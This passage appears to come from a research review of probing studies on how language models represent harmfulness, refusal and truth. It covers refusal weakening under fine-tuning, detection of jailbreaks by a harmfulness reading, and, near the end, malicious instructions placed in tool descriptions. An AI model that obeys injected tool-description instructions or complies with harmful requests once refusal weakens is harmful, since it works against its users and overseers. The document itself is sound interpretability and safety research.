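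Scores are lower on broader safety benchmarks. Sim and Park's best layers have an average AUROC of 0.941, which corresponds to a d' of 2.2, slightly below the 2.4 for supplied answers. These benchmarks also have more varied wording, so uncertain labels may not be the cause of the lower scores. A direct test would be to have several people label the same requests, then compare the probe's scores on requests where they agree with its scores on requests where they disagree.

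Bad labels can also make a probe look better than it is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports that automatic rules for marking generated answers can create a signal that still appears in tests on other data. In the same setting, a baseline using only ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes of the model's activations. The d' of 1.0 for a model's own answers may therefore partly reflect how researchers marked those answers, even though the labels were balanced.

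### Toxicity and truth in the same models

No study has isolated the cause of the gap. The closest comparison is in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), which examined probes for toxicity, truthfulness, sentiment and reasoning in two base models. Its toxic examples were rude or abusive sentences paired with politer versions, so it covers offensive language rather than harmful requests. The table gives the probes' accuracy, with the corresponding d' in brackets.

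| Model | Toxicity | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% (2.6) | 88.2% (2.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.9% (2.7) | 55.2% (0.3) |

The gap almost disappears in Gemma but is very large in the smaller Llama. A model may need to know little more than the word to recognise an insult, while a small model may lack the facts to judge a statement or fail to compare the statement with the facts it has. With only two models, from different families, we can't tell whether these explanations or other differences between the models account for the result.

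To find out what the probes depend on, Palit and colleagues traced each probe's score back through the model:

1. Fit a difference-of-means probe for a concept, and score each prompt with it.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates their outputs as sums of a few active features.
3. Hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed, and calculate how much each feature contributes to the score.

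In Gemma, two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and each was active in about half the prompts. The most informative features for truthfulness were mostly in the middle layers, and several were active in only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts.

This pattern fits both the vocabulary and the retrieval explanations, but the design of the data made part of it likely. Each toxic sentence differed from its partner mainly in its offensive words, so the probe was bound to rely on them. One of the features that Palit and colleagues call falsehood detectors responds to place names, which can't by themselves show that a statement is false. The probe may therefore also have picked up differences between the three combined factual datasets.

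They then removed features and measured the effect on the probe's score and the model's next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut the probe's toxicity score for Gemma from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features cut the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token for 25% of prompts. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the next token reduced the truthfulness score to 2.9 and changed the next token for 67% of prompts. Truthfulness therefore seems to overlap more with ordinary text prediction than toxicity does, perhaps because a model uses the same facts to judge a statement and to continue it.

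## What changes inside the model, and at which token, when refusal changes

The first two views make different predictions about a chat model that begins to comply with harmful requests. If tuning only connected an existing recognition of harm to refusal, the model's activations should still separate harmful from harmless requests after refusal weakens. If tuning created that separation, the separation could weaken too. The result also depends on the token at which activations are measured, because a chat model finishes reading the request at one token and starts its reply from another.

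### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the template

Zhao and colleagues studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They formed one cluster from the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another from those for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for requests the model got wrong, either harmful ones it answered or harmless ones it refused.

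At the request's last token, the model's representations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the template's last token, they grouped by whether the model had answered or refused, regardless of whether the request was harmful.

The wrongly refused requests are also evidence against the sceptics' argument. Most of the harmless requests that chat models refuse sound dangerous, so if alarming words had determined the clusters, these requests should have been grouped with the harmful ones at both tokens.

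Similarly, jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal reading, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector that classifies a prompt by its harmfulness reading. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of the jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to flag unsafe text, caught 17.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weak evidence that the two are separate concepts, because a difference in token position alone can produce a large angle. Llorente-Saguer took two directions for the same harmfulness label from different token positions, and they were about 73 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.29).

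The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions may also depend on the model. *HARC* (2026) compares the two directions in five families of instruction-tuned models, at the end of the prompt and during the response. They were clearly distinct during the response in every family, but how distinct they were at the end of the prompt varied by family.

### The reply inversion experiment

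Adding either direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the correct answer is an agreeable word for a harmful request and a refusing word for a harmless one. They asked the model whether a user's request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

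| Request in the question | Answer without a change | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (make a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (make a bomb) | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The main result is in the harmless row, where adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests in one task and changes its answer from "No" to "Certainly" in the other. A direction that makes later layers treat the request as harmful explains both effects, because a harmful request calls for a refusal in the first task and "Certainly" in the second. A direction that simply promoted refusing words would have left the answer at "No", and one that simply promoted agreeable words would not have made the model refuse.

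The refusal direction's effect is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same. But a direction that pushes the model towards the word "No" would give the same result even if the judgment had changed. In the harmful row, adding the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No", which suggests such a push. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the judgment of harm unchanged.

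### Frozen probes on 138 fine-tuned models

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and report that this barely changed the harmfulness reading. Cao and colleagues ran a much larger test with ordinary training data, which can weaken refusal even though nothing in it concerns harm. They fine-tuned eight aligned chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, three times on each of five ordinary datasets. They also made 18 versions of two of the models by updating all the weights, for a total of 138 fine-tuned models.

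In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Cao and colleagues say that refusal weakened in these models and held in the other 54. They froze the probes from each aligned model, applied them to its fine-tuned versions, and measured how much of the original separation remained:

retention = d'(fine-tuned model) / d'(aligned model)

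They summarised each model by its median retention over layers between 50% and 95% of the way through.

Harmful and harmless requests remained separable at the request's last token in all 138 models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and retention between 0.97 and 1.13. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, but the frozen probe still separated the two kinds of request as well as before. Retention at this token was unrelated to the rise in compliance (Spearman correlation 0.16).

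At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had held. Across all 138 models, retention fell as compliance rose, with a correlation of −0.87. Within each of the eight original models, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.69.

The aligned models' thresholds now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. No harmless request crossed to the harmful side in any model. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, but the probes' scores still separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981 (equivalent to a d' of about 2.9).

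The separation d' can shrink because the class means move closer together or because the scores spread out. Both happened where refusal weakened. The gap between the means fell to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives an expected d' of 0.41 times its original value, close to the measured 0.38. The spread grew because some harmful requests moved much further than others.

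These results strongly favour the first view over the idea that weaker refusal means weaker recognition. The second view also remains possible, because the aligned models had a large separation at the template's last token that rose and fell with refusal.

### What the controls rule out

A frozen probe can lose accuracy either because the information has disappeared or because the model has rearranged it. Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and requests. The table gives the median retention.

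| Probe or test set | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe trained again on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs of requests with equal word counts | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
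| XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Training a new linear probe raised retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67, recovering nearly half of the loss. So fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly made the classes harder for any linear probe to separate. The frozen nonlinear probe lost less than the frozen linear one, but the two ratios aren't strictly comparable because the nonlinear probe's score isn't a weighted sum of the activations.

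The length probe predicted whether a request was longer than the median for its class, a label almost unrelated to harm. It tests whether fine-tuning disturbs everything at the template's last token. Some disturbance is likely there whether or not refusal changes, because each model computes the first word of its answer at that token and all the fine-tuning was on answers. The length probe also lost separation at this token, and the loss was somewhat larger where refusal weakened.

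General disturbance therefore explains part of the drop, but the harmfulness reading follows refusal much more closely than the length reading does. Retention was lower in models where refusal weakened than in models where it held, by 0.14 for length and 0.49 for harmfulness. For all eight original models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal kept less of the harmfulness separation than every version where refusal held. For length, this was true of only two of the eight. However, length is only one control, and the aligned models' length probes were less accurate to begin with.

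The contrast between the request's last token and the template's last token appears in every test, but its size depends heavily on the prompts. Where refusal weakened, the harmfulness probe kept a median of 0.84 of its separation at the request's last token on unseen sources, compared with nearly all of it on the main test set. Some of that higher retention probably came from differences between the datasets, which a fine-tuned model continues to represent regardless of changes to its safety training. AUROC on the unseen sources fell by at most 0.07, so most of the separation survived. On XSTest, the loss at the template's last token was 20%, a third of the loss on the main test set.

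Activations at the request can change even when retention is good. Where refusal weakened, the median activation at the request's last token moved by 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless means, and in some models by up to 1.5 times that distance. Most of this movement must either have been in directions the probe ignores or have shifted both classes equally.

### Depth, time and individual requests

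At the template's last token, the models with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, earliest in OLMo-2-13B and latest in Qwen3-32B. This range overlaps with the published safety layers, though those were found in other models. Retention was lowest in the last third of the layers. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible halfway through, so the last layers' role in choosing the next word doesn't fully explain it. At the request's last token, the two groups looked the same at every layer.

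Cao and colleagues also probed the outputs of attention and MLP blocks separately. At the template's last token, where refusal weakened, median retention was 0.48 for attention outputs and 0.37 for MLP outputs. This agrees with *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, which traces recognition of harm mainly to attention and the writing of a refusal mainly to MLP blocks.

The relationship with refusal also holds for individual requests. Each request is scored on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one. In the models with weakened refusal, harmful requests that the model answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the median for the answered requests was still 0.95.

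In the fine-tuned models, the score at the template's last token separated answered from refused harmful requests with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the model. The aligned models' scores for the same requests gave only 0.45 to 0.68, so the answered requests weren't simply those that were borderline for the aligned model.

The score tends to track whether the model will refuse, but it doesn't always predict the response. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 0.97, and the model refused. The score for a third request, about growing resistant bacteria at home, fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a warning instead of its usual refusal.

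The score's level is also hard to compare between models. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation where its refusal weakened. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance rose by at most 8 points. A developer could use the score to rank fine-tuned versions of one model, but not to estimate how often a new model will refuse.

For 40 of the fine-tuning runs, Cao and colleagues also took readings during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after an eighth of the training, close to its final 0.45. Compliance had risen by 9 points, less than half of its final rise of 22. The reading changed sooner than the behaviour, but this order would be likely even if the first change did not cause the second. A score can drift from the first step, while compliance rises only once a request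 has moved far enough for the model to answer it.

### From base model to tuned model

Fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary data starts from a model that has already learned to refuse. Short training on unrelated examples may leave the model's recognition of harm intact even if alignment created that recognition. To find out where the recognition came from, researchers have to compare the aligned model with its base model.

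Tsatsos did this for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training a probe on each to separate the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest, then applying it unchanged to two of that model's successors. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model. The table gives AUROC, with the angle between the base model's harmfulness direction and the successor's in brackets.

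| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on chat model | Chat model's own probe | Base probe on distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 (34°) | 0.899 | 0.875 (35°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 (24°) | 0.948 | 0.897 (35°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 (17°) | 0.951 | 0.903 (31°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 (17°) | 0.948 | 0.942 (31°) |

The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but no probe lost more than 0.011 AUROC, and most gained a little. On prompts from OR-Bench that the probes had not seen, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The base models therefore already had most of the separation that a linear probe can find in the chat models.

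After tuning, a probe trained and tested on each chat model did better than one trained and tested on its base model, by about 0.2 to 0.5 in d'. Lee, Lee and colleagues found a similar gain with a different dataset. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports no systematic improvement in how well harmfulness can be decoded after post-training, so the gain may not appear in every model or dataset. It also reports that post-training makes MLP blocks write refusals more strongly, mostly in late layers and at the start of the answer.

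### Why a rotated direction can still work

Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds in the successor's activation space. The cloud centres are a distance a apart, and each cloud has standard deviation σ in every direction. A probe that points from one centre to the other has a d' of a/σ. If the probe is tilted by an angle θ, it sees the centres only a cos θ apart, and the spread stays the same:

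d'(transferred) = d'(own) × cos θ

Even a rotation that looks large reduces a probe's separation only slightly. After a rotation of 30°, the probe keeps 87% of the separation. In the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, or a d' of 2.09. Multiplying that d' by the cosine of 35° gives 1.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89, close to the base probe's score of 0.897.

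Real activation clouds aren't round, and a linear probe can separate them better than the formula predicts. The probe doesn't detect movement at right angles to its weights, so a direction can rotate a long way without narrowing the gap the probe measures. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the formula predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos treats this difference as exploratory because it comes from only four models, and the chat models showed no consistent difference.

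Llorente-Saguer's results for Gemma-3 are a more extreme example of how poorly the angle between two directions predicts whether one can replace the other as a probe. Tuning had rotated the harmfulness direction by 73°, so the formula predicts that using the base direction would lower the AUROC from 0.979 to about 0.72. The actual AUROC was 0.922.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts.

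### What the transferred probes detect

A probe can also transfer because both models represent the same words. Tsatsos's probes clearly beat the text-only baseline on XSTest, but on the OR-Bench prompts the base probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the baseline. The smallest gap, in Llama-3.1-8B, was within the margin of error.

At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so the signal that carries over from base to tuned model is partly a response to the appearance of harm. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

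Cao and colleagues found a related difference between the two tokens in their aligned models. The probe at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from unseen sources, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. The probe at the request's last token flagged 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and only 1% to 6% of the harmless prompts. Aligned models tend to refuse these harmless prompts, so the result supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the template's last token reflects the inclination to refuse. The probe at the request's last token tracks actual harm more closely, but at its original threshold it misses many harmful requests from unseen sources.

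### Why base and tuned refusal directions differ

Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction of a base model has very low cosine similarity with that of its tuned version and mostly fails to make the tuned model refuse. This seems to conflict with Tsatsos's result, since both studies computed directions from harmful and harmless prompts in base models and their chat versions. But they made the comparison differently.

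| | Tsatsos | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | The same raw text for both models | A home-made template for the base model, the official one for the tuned model |
| Token | Average of the last eight tokens of the prompt | Last token of the template, except in the base and supervised versions of Llama |
| How they chose the layer or direction | Best separation of safe and unsafe prompts | Strongest effect on refusal |
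| Test on the tuned model | Whether the base probe separates the classes | Whether adding the base direction causes refusals |

The most likely explanation is that tuning largely preserves the harmfulness direction at the request tokens and changes the refusal direction at the template tokens. This is an inference from studies with different designs, and no one has yet tested it on a single pair of models.

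The token position matters most in Llama. Du and colleagues used the fourth-to-last token for the base model, whose template adds only a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon after the request. If the tokeniser turns each of these into one token, the fourth-to-last token is the last token of the request. In that case, the base model's "refusal direction" is what other researchers would call a harmfulness direction, and Du and colleagues compared different tokens as well as different models.

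Token position can't explain the results for Gemma and Qwen, because both directions came from the last token, but formatting might contribute. In Gemma, the home-made template opened the reply with "assistant:", while the official one uses "model". In Qwen, the two templates were almost identical, and the base direction transferred better than in Gemma. But the Qwen model was also far smaller, so formatting may not be the reason for the better transfer.

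Du and colleagues also kept the direction with the strongest effect on refusal in each model, which could widen the gap. A base model refuses for different reasons and in different words from a chat model, and the base Llama refused only 21% of harmful requests. The direction that best triggers those refusals may not be the one that best separates harmful from harmless requests. In every pair, though, both directions came from the same layer, so a difference in depth can't explain the gap.

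The two tests also measure different properties of a direction. A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests in a model without causing refusals, because the later layers may respond to something else. Low cosine similarity alone doesn't establish whether a direction does either, as the 73° rotation in Gemma-3 shows. Du and colleagues didn't test whether the base model's refusal direction could classify requests in the tuned model, and Tsatsos didn't test whether the base model's harmfulness direction could make the tuned model refuse.

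These differences in method probably don't explain everything, because the refusal direction does seem to change with tuning. Adding the base Llama's direction to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but adding it to the instruction-tuned model produced a refusal rate of only 8%. The direction from the separately trained supervised version produced a rate of 98% in the instruction-tuned model, even though it came from a different template token.

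Nguyen and colleagues trained base models themselves, which provides further evidence from the original alignment step. They compared directions at every layer without selecting the most effective one. All three training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. When they recomputed the directions from random subsets of the prompts, the results had cosine similarities above 0.9 in most cases, and 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the tuned Qwen models, so chance differences between prompts are unlikely to explain the change.

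If this reconciliation is right, a probe trained on a base model and then frozen should transfer well to the tuned model at the request's last token and worse at the template's last token, even when both models receive exactly the same tokens. The best test would use a model such as OLMo 2, whose developers publish the versions from successive stages of tuning. Researchers could see whether the probe's reading at the template changes when the model first learns to refuse, and whether supervised fine-tuning or the later preference training changes it more.

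## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered many harmful requests that a probe could still identify as harmful, so a model can carry information that doesn't determine its answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how models plan rhymes, suggests this could happen when attention copies a rhyme word to the end of a line, where a probe finds it, but no later computation reads it from there. Intervening on the activations can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds.

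### The model's answer as another linear readout

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) points out that a model's own answer is roughly a linear readout of its activations. When the model chooses between one-token answers A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ (u_A − u_B) · h

Here h is the final vector at the last token, and u_A and u_B are the model's output vectors for the two answers. A linear probe on h uses weights fitted to labelled examples instead of u_A − u_B, which the model learned in training.

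If the probe is more accurate than the model's answers, h contains information that the model's own readout doesn't use. But the probe may also have learned something about the task from its labels, such as what kind of answer a benchmark counts as correct. This complicates every claim that a model "knows more than it says".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that a model must encode its decision to refuse, because it computes the refusal from its activations, but need not encode whether its answer is true. In that study, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the strongest baseline that used features of the prompt. On this argument, we should expect a refusal probe to work just before the reply, but it may be reading the decision without the reasons for it.

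### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation. Let M be the model's preference for one answer over another, measured as a difference in log-probability, and let g be the gradient of M with respect to the activation h. For a small strength α,

M(h + αv) − M(h) ≈ α (g · v)

The labels determine v, but g depends on what the later layers do. Suppose two coordinates carry the same label with equal noise, and later layers use only the second. A probe can read the label equally well from either, but adding to the first doesn't change the answer.

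Adding Du and colleagues' truth directions to a model's activations changed its answers, and so did adding the harmfulness direction in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. Later layers can therefore respond to these directions. But a large addition may create activations that never occur naturally, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction in ordinary use.

Removing the direction tests this reliance more directly. If v has length 1, the edited activation is

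h′ = h − (v · h) v

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the tuned Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly. A truth direction at layer 20 still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features and removed 16 at a time:

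| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's output | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features that the probe weighted most did not affect the answer most. Removing them took away more than twice as much of the activation's length as removing the 16 shared features did, so their weaker effect can't be due to a smaller disturbance of the activations.

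The direction affects the model's answers, but perhaps not by supplying information about what is true. In a sample of 800 statements, the model had answered "True" to 710. Removing the shared features changed 86 of those answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may mostly have supported a general tendency to answer "True".

The third intervention, swapping, is the patching that Du and colleagues used. The new activation is realistic, but it brings along everything else that differs between the inputs. At the end of the network, swapping the final vector at the last token completely transfers the next-token probabilities, whatever property the researcher had in mind, because that vector determines them.

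### Facts that the output ranks wrongly

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the most careful case that models hold factual knowledge their outputs don't express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a score S ranks candidate answers to a question:

K = share of (correct, incorrect) answer pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

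They tested this on tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it was missing, and had a language model grade every candidate. The internal score came from a linear probe. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

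One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Of the six candidate answers shown, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Its generation probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

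The probe had a higher K than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These are relative gains, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. This result is hard to explain if the probe only measures how likely the model is to say something.

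The practical gain was much smaller. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so many of the correct answers it could recognise were never sampled. The probe had also been trained on labelled answers about the same four relations, while the output scores involved no training on the task.

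### Scoring answers separately or side by side

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the correct and wrong answers to 50 exam questions, then used it to score each option on new questions. In five tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, these scores beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on factual exams and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

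But their output baseline scored each answer separately by its length-adjusted probability, so the options never appeared together in a prompt. A model may choose more accurately when they do.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) also tested the tuned Llama-3.1-8B in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, so their results provide an independent check. They showed the model all the options and trained a "knowledge probe" to predict the correct one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

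| How the answer was chosen | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer separately (Armstrong and colleagues) | 46 | 29 |
| Direction from 50 questions (Armstrong and colleagues) | 59 | 80 |
| Model's choice among displayed options (Park and colleagues) | 85 | 57 |
| Knowledge probe (Park and colleagues) | 85 | 76 |

The two studies used different numbers of options, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the ARC column suggests that Armstrong and colleagues' gap on that test came largely from their output baseline, which scored the answers one at a time. When the model saw all the options together, it could usually choose the right one.

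This objection doesn't necessarily undermine Gekhman and colleagues' result. Their questions concern obscure facts, and many of the correct answers never appear in the model's output. A multiple-choice test supplies the correct answer, so it can't detect a failure to produce one. Their comparison included P(True), in which the model checks an answer, but not a format in which the model compares candidates. If such a format helped as much as it did on ARC, the gap they found might shrink considerably.

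Other studies suggest that activations usually provide some information beyond what is in the output, though often not much. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with information from the output and gained 0.03 to 0.06 AUROC on multiple-choice questions, but at most 0.004 on a task where the output was nearly sufficient by itself.

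*Revealing economic facts* (2025) gives some support to Gekhman and colleagues. Linear probes trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. Some of these estimates needed no labelled data on the statistic being estimated, so the probes can't have learned those answers from labels.

### Knowledge and prediction probes

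Park and colleagues also trained a "prediction probe" on the same activations as the knowledge probe, to identify the option the model would choose. Both probes worked well, so the activations contained both the correct answer and the answer the model would give, even when these differed. The two probes relied on different directions, and the angle between them approached 90 degrees in later layers.

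The knowledge probe was about 20 points more accurate than the model on TruthfulQA, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On science exams and most of the other knowledge tests, the probe's accuracy was within a point of the model's.

This pattern suggests that the probe may have learned which kinds of answers tend to be correct on certain benchmarks. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer to about half the questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on BBQ can learn that this option is often correct even if the model hasn't identified a particular text as ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that a similar explanation may also apply to TruthfulQA. A direction derived from TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy on that benchmark by about 38 points or more,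 while one derived from science questions raised it by only 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models.

Park and colleagues then edited the activations so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's. Leaving out the offsets, and with one option for simplicity, the smallest edit that does this is

h′ = h + [(k · h − p · h) / |p|²] p

where k and p are the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes. Applied at six layers, the full version raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%.

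The result is good evidence that later layers use the directions the prediction probe found, because the edit moves the activation only along p. It isn't evidence that the model uses k, because the researchers compute k · h themselves and write the result into p. An equally accurate score from an outside source would have improved the answers just as well. The experiment is consistent with the model holding the correct answer without using it, but also with the knowledge probe having learned patterns specific to the benchmark.

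### Clinical hazards that a model misses

The gap matters most when a model fails to act on a danger that a probe can read. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which physicians had marked as hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the 144, but a linear probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

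Basu and colleagues calculate this 53-point gap between knowledge and action by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The model also flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. If its judgments followed the Gaussian model used for d′, its detection and false-alarm rates would correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 and an AUROC of about 0.74. A better program for interpreting the model's replies raised the measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so part of the original gap came from misread answers.

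The probe's score is also weaker evidence of clinical knowledge than it looks. Its AUROC was above 0.95 at every layer, including layer 0, and it used an average over all the input tokens, so vocabulary alone could explain much of its success. Differences between the two sources of cases could also have helped the probe. Physicians wrote 200 cases, 66% of them hazards, and the other 200 were real messages, 6% of them hazards. A classifier that only recognised the source would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

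To correct the model, Basu and colleagues took the difference between its average activations for hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed, scaled that difference to length 1, and added a multiple of the resulting vector at layer 23.

| Direction | Strength α | Missed hazards corrected, of 79 | Correct detections disrupted, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught minus missed | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random | 1 | 7 | 7 |
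| Random | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Caught minus missed | 10 | 19 | 4 |

At the standard strength, the direction did no better than a random one. At the strongest setting, it corrected 15 more cases than it disrupted. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that setting, but the random result at strength 5 makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation. These counts cover only hazards, so the stronger setting might also have produced more false alarms on benign cases.

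The experiment shows how hard it is to repair a model's answers by adding one direction. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses what the probe reads, because a different direction was added. The added direction's cosine similarity with the direction from benign to hazardous cases was only 0.50. Adding the benign-to-hazardous direction, at strengths comparable to the actual difference between benign and hazardous cases, would have been a more direct test.

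### When probing and swapping disagree

Probe scores can also be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) compared malicious instructions in a user's message with the same instructions in a software tool's description. Llama-3.3-70B followed them less often in tool descriptions, but at all four layers tested, linear probes were 2 to 12 points more accurate at separating malicious from benign text in user messages.

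Swapping the last token's activation between malicious and benign prompts moved the output in the expected direction at layers 48 and 64 of 80, had no clear effect at layer 32, and moved it in the opposite direction at layer 16. The first token of the reply differed between the malicious and benign prompts in only six of 50 cases. In those six, swapping in the malicious activation at layers 48 and 64 produced the malicious prompt's token five times, and the reverse swap produced the benign prompt's token all six times.

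Syed and Yasaei found that their probes were 87% to 99% accurate within each channel but failed to transfer between channels. They conclude that the model encodes the signal nonlinearly and that linear probes miss it, but the failed transfer could simply mean that each channel has its own linear direction. The swaps moved whole activations, so they can't show whether the relevant part is linear.

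They also tested GPT-OSS-120B. Probes were at least 94% accurate at every layer, but the share of the output difference that a swap transferred rose from 0.08 at the first layer to 1.00 at the last. The last value had to be 1.00, for the reason given earlier. The low values at early layers are more informative, because nearly perfect probes there read information that, at that token, had little effect on the output.

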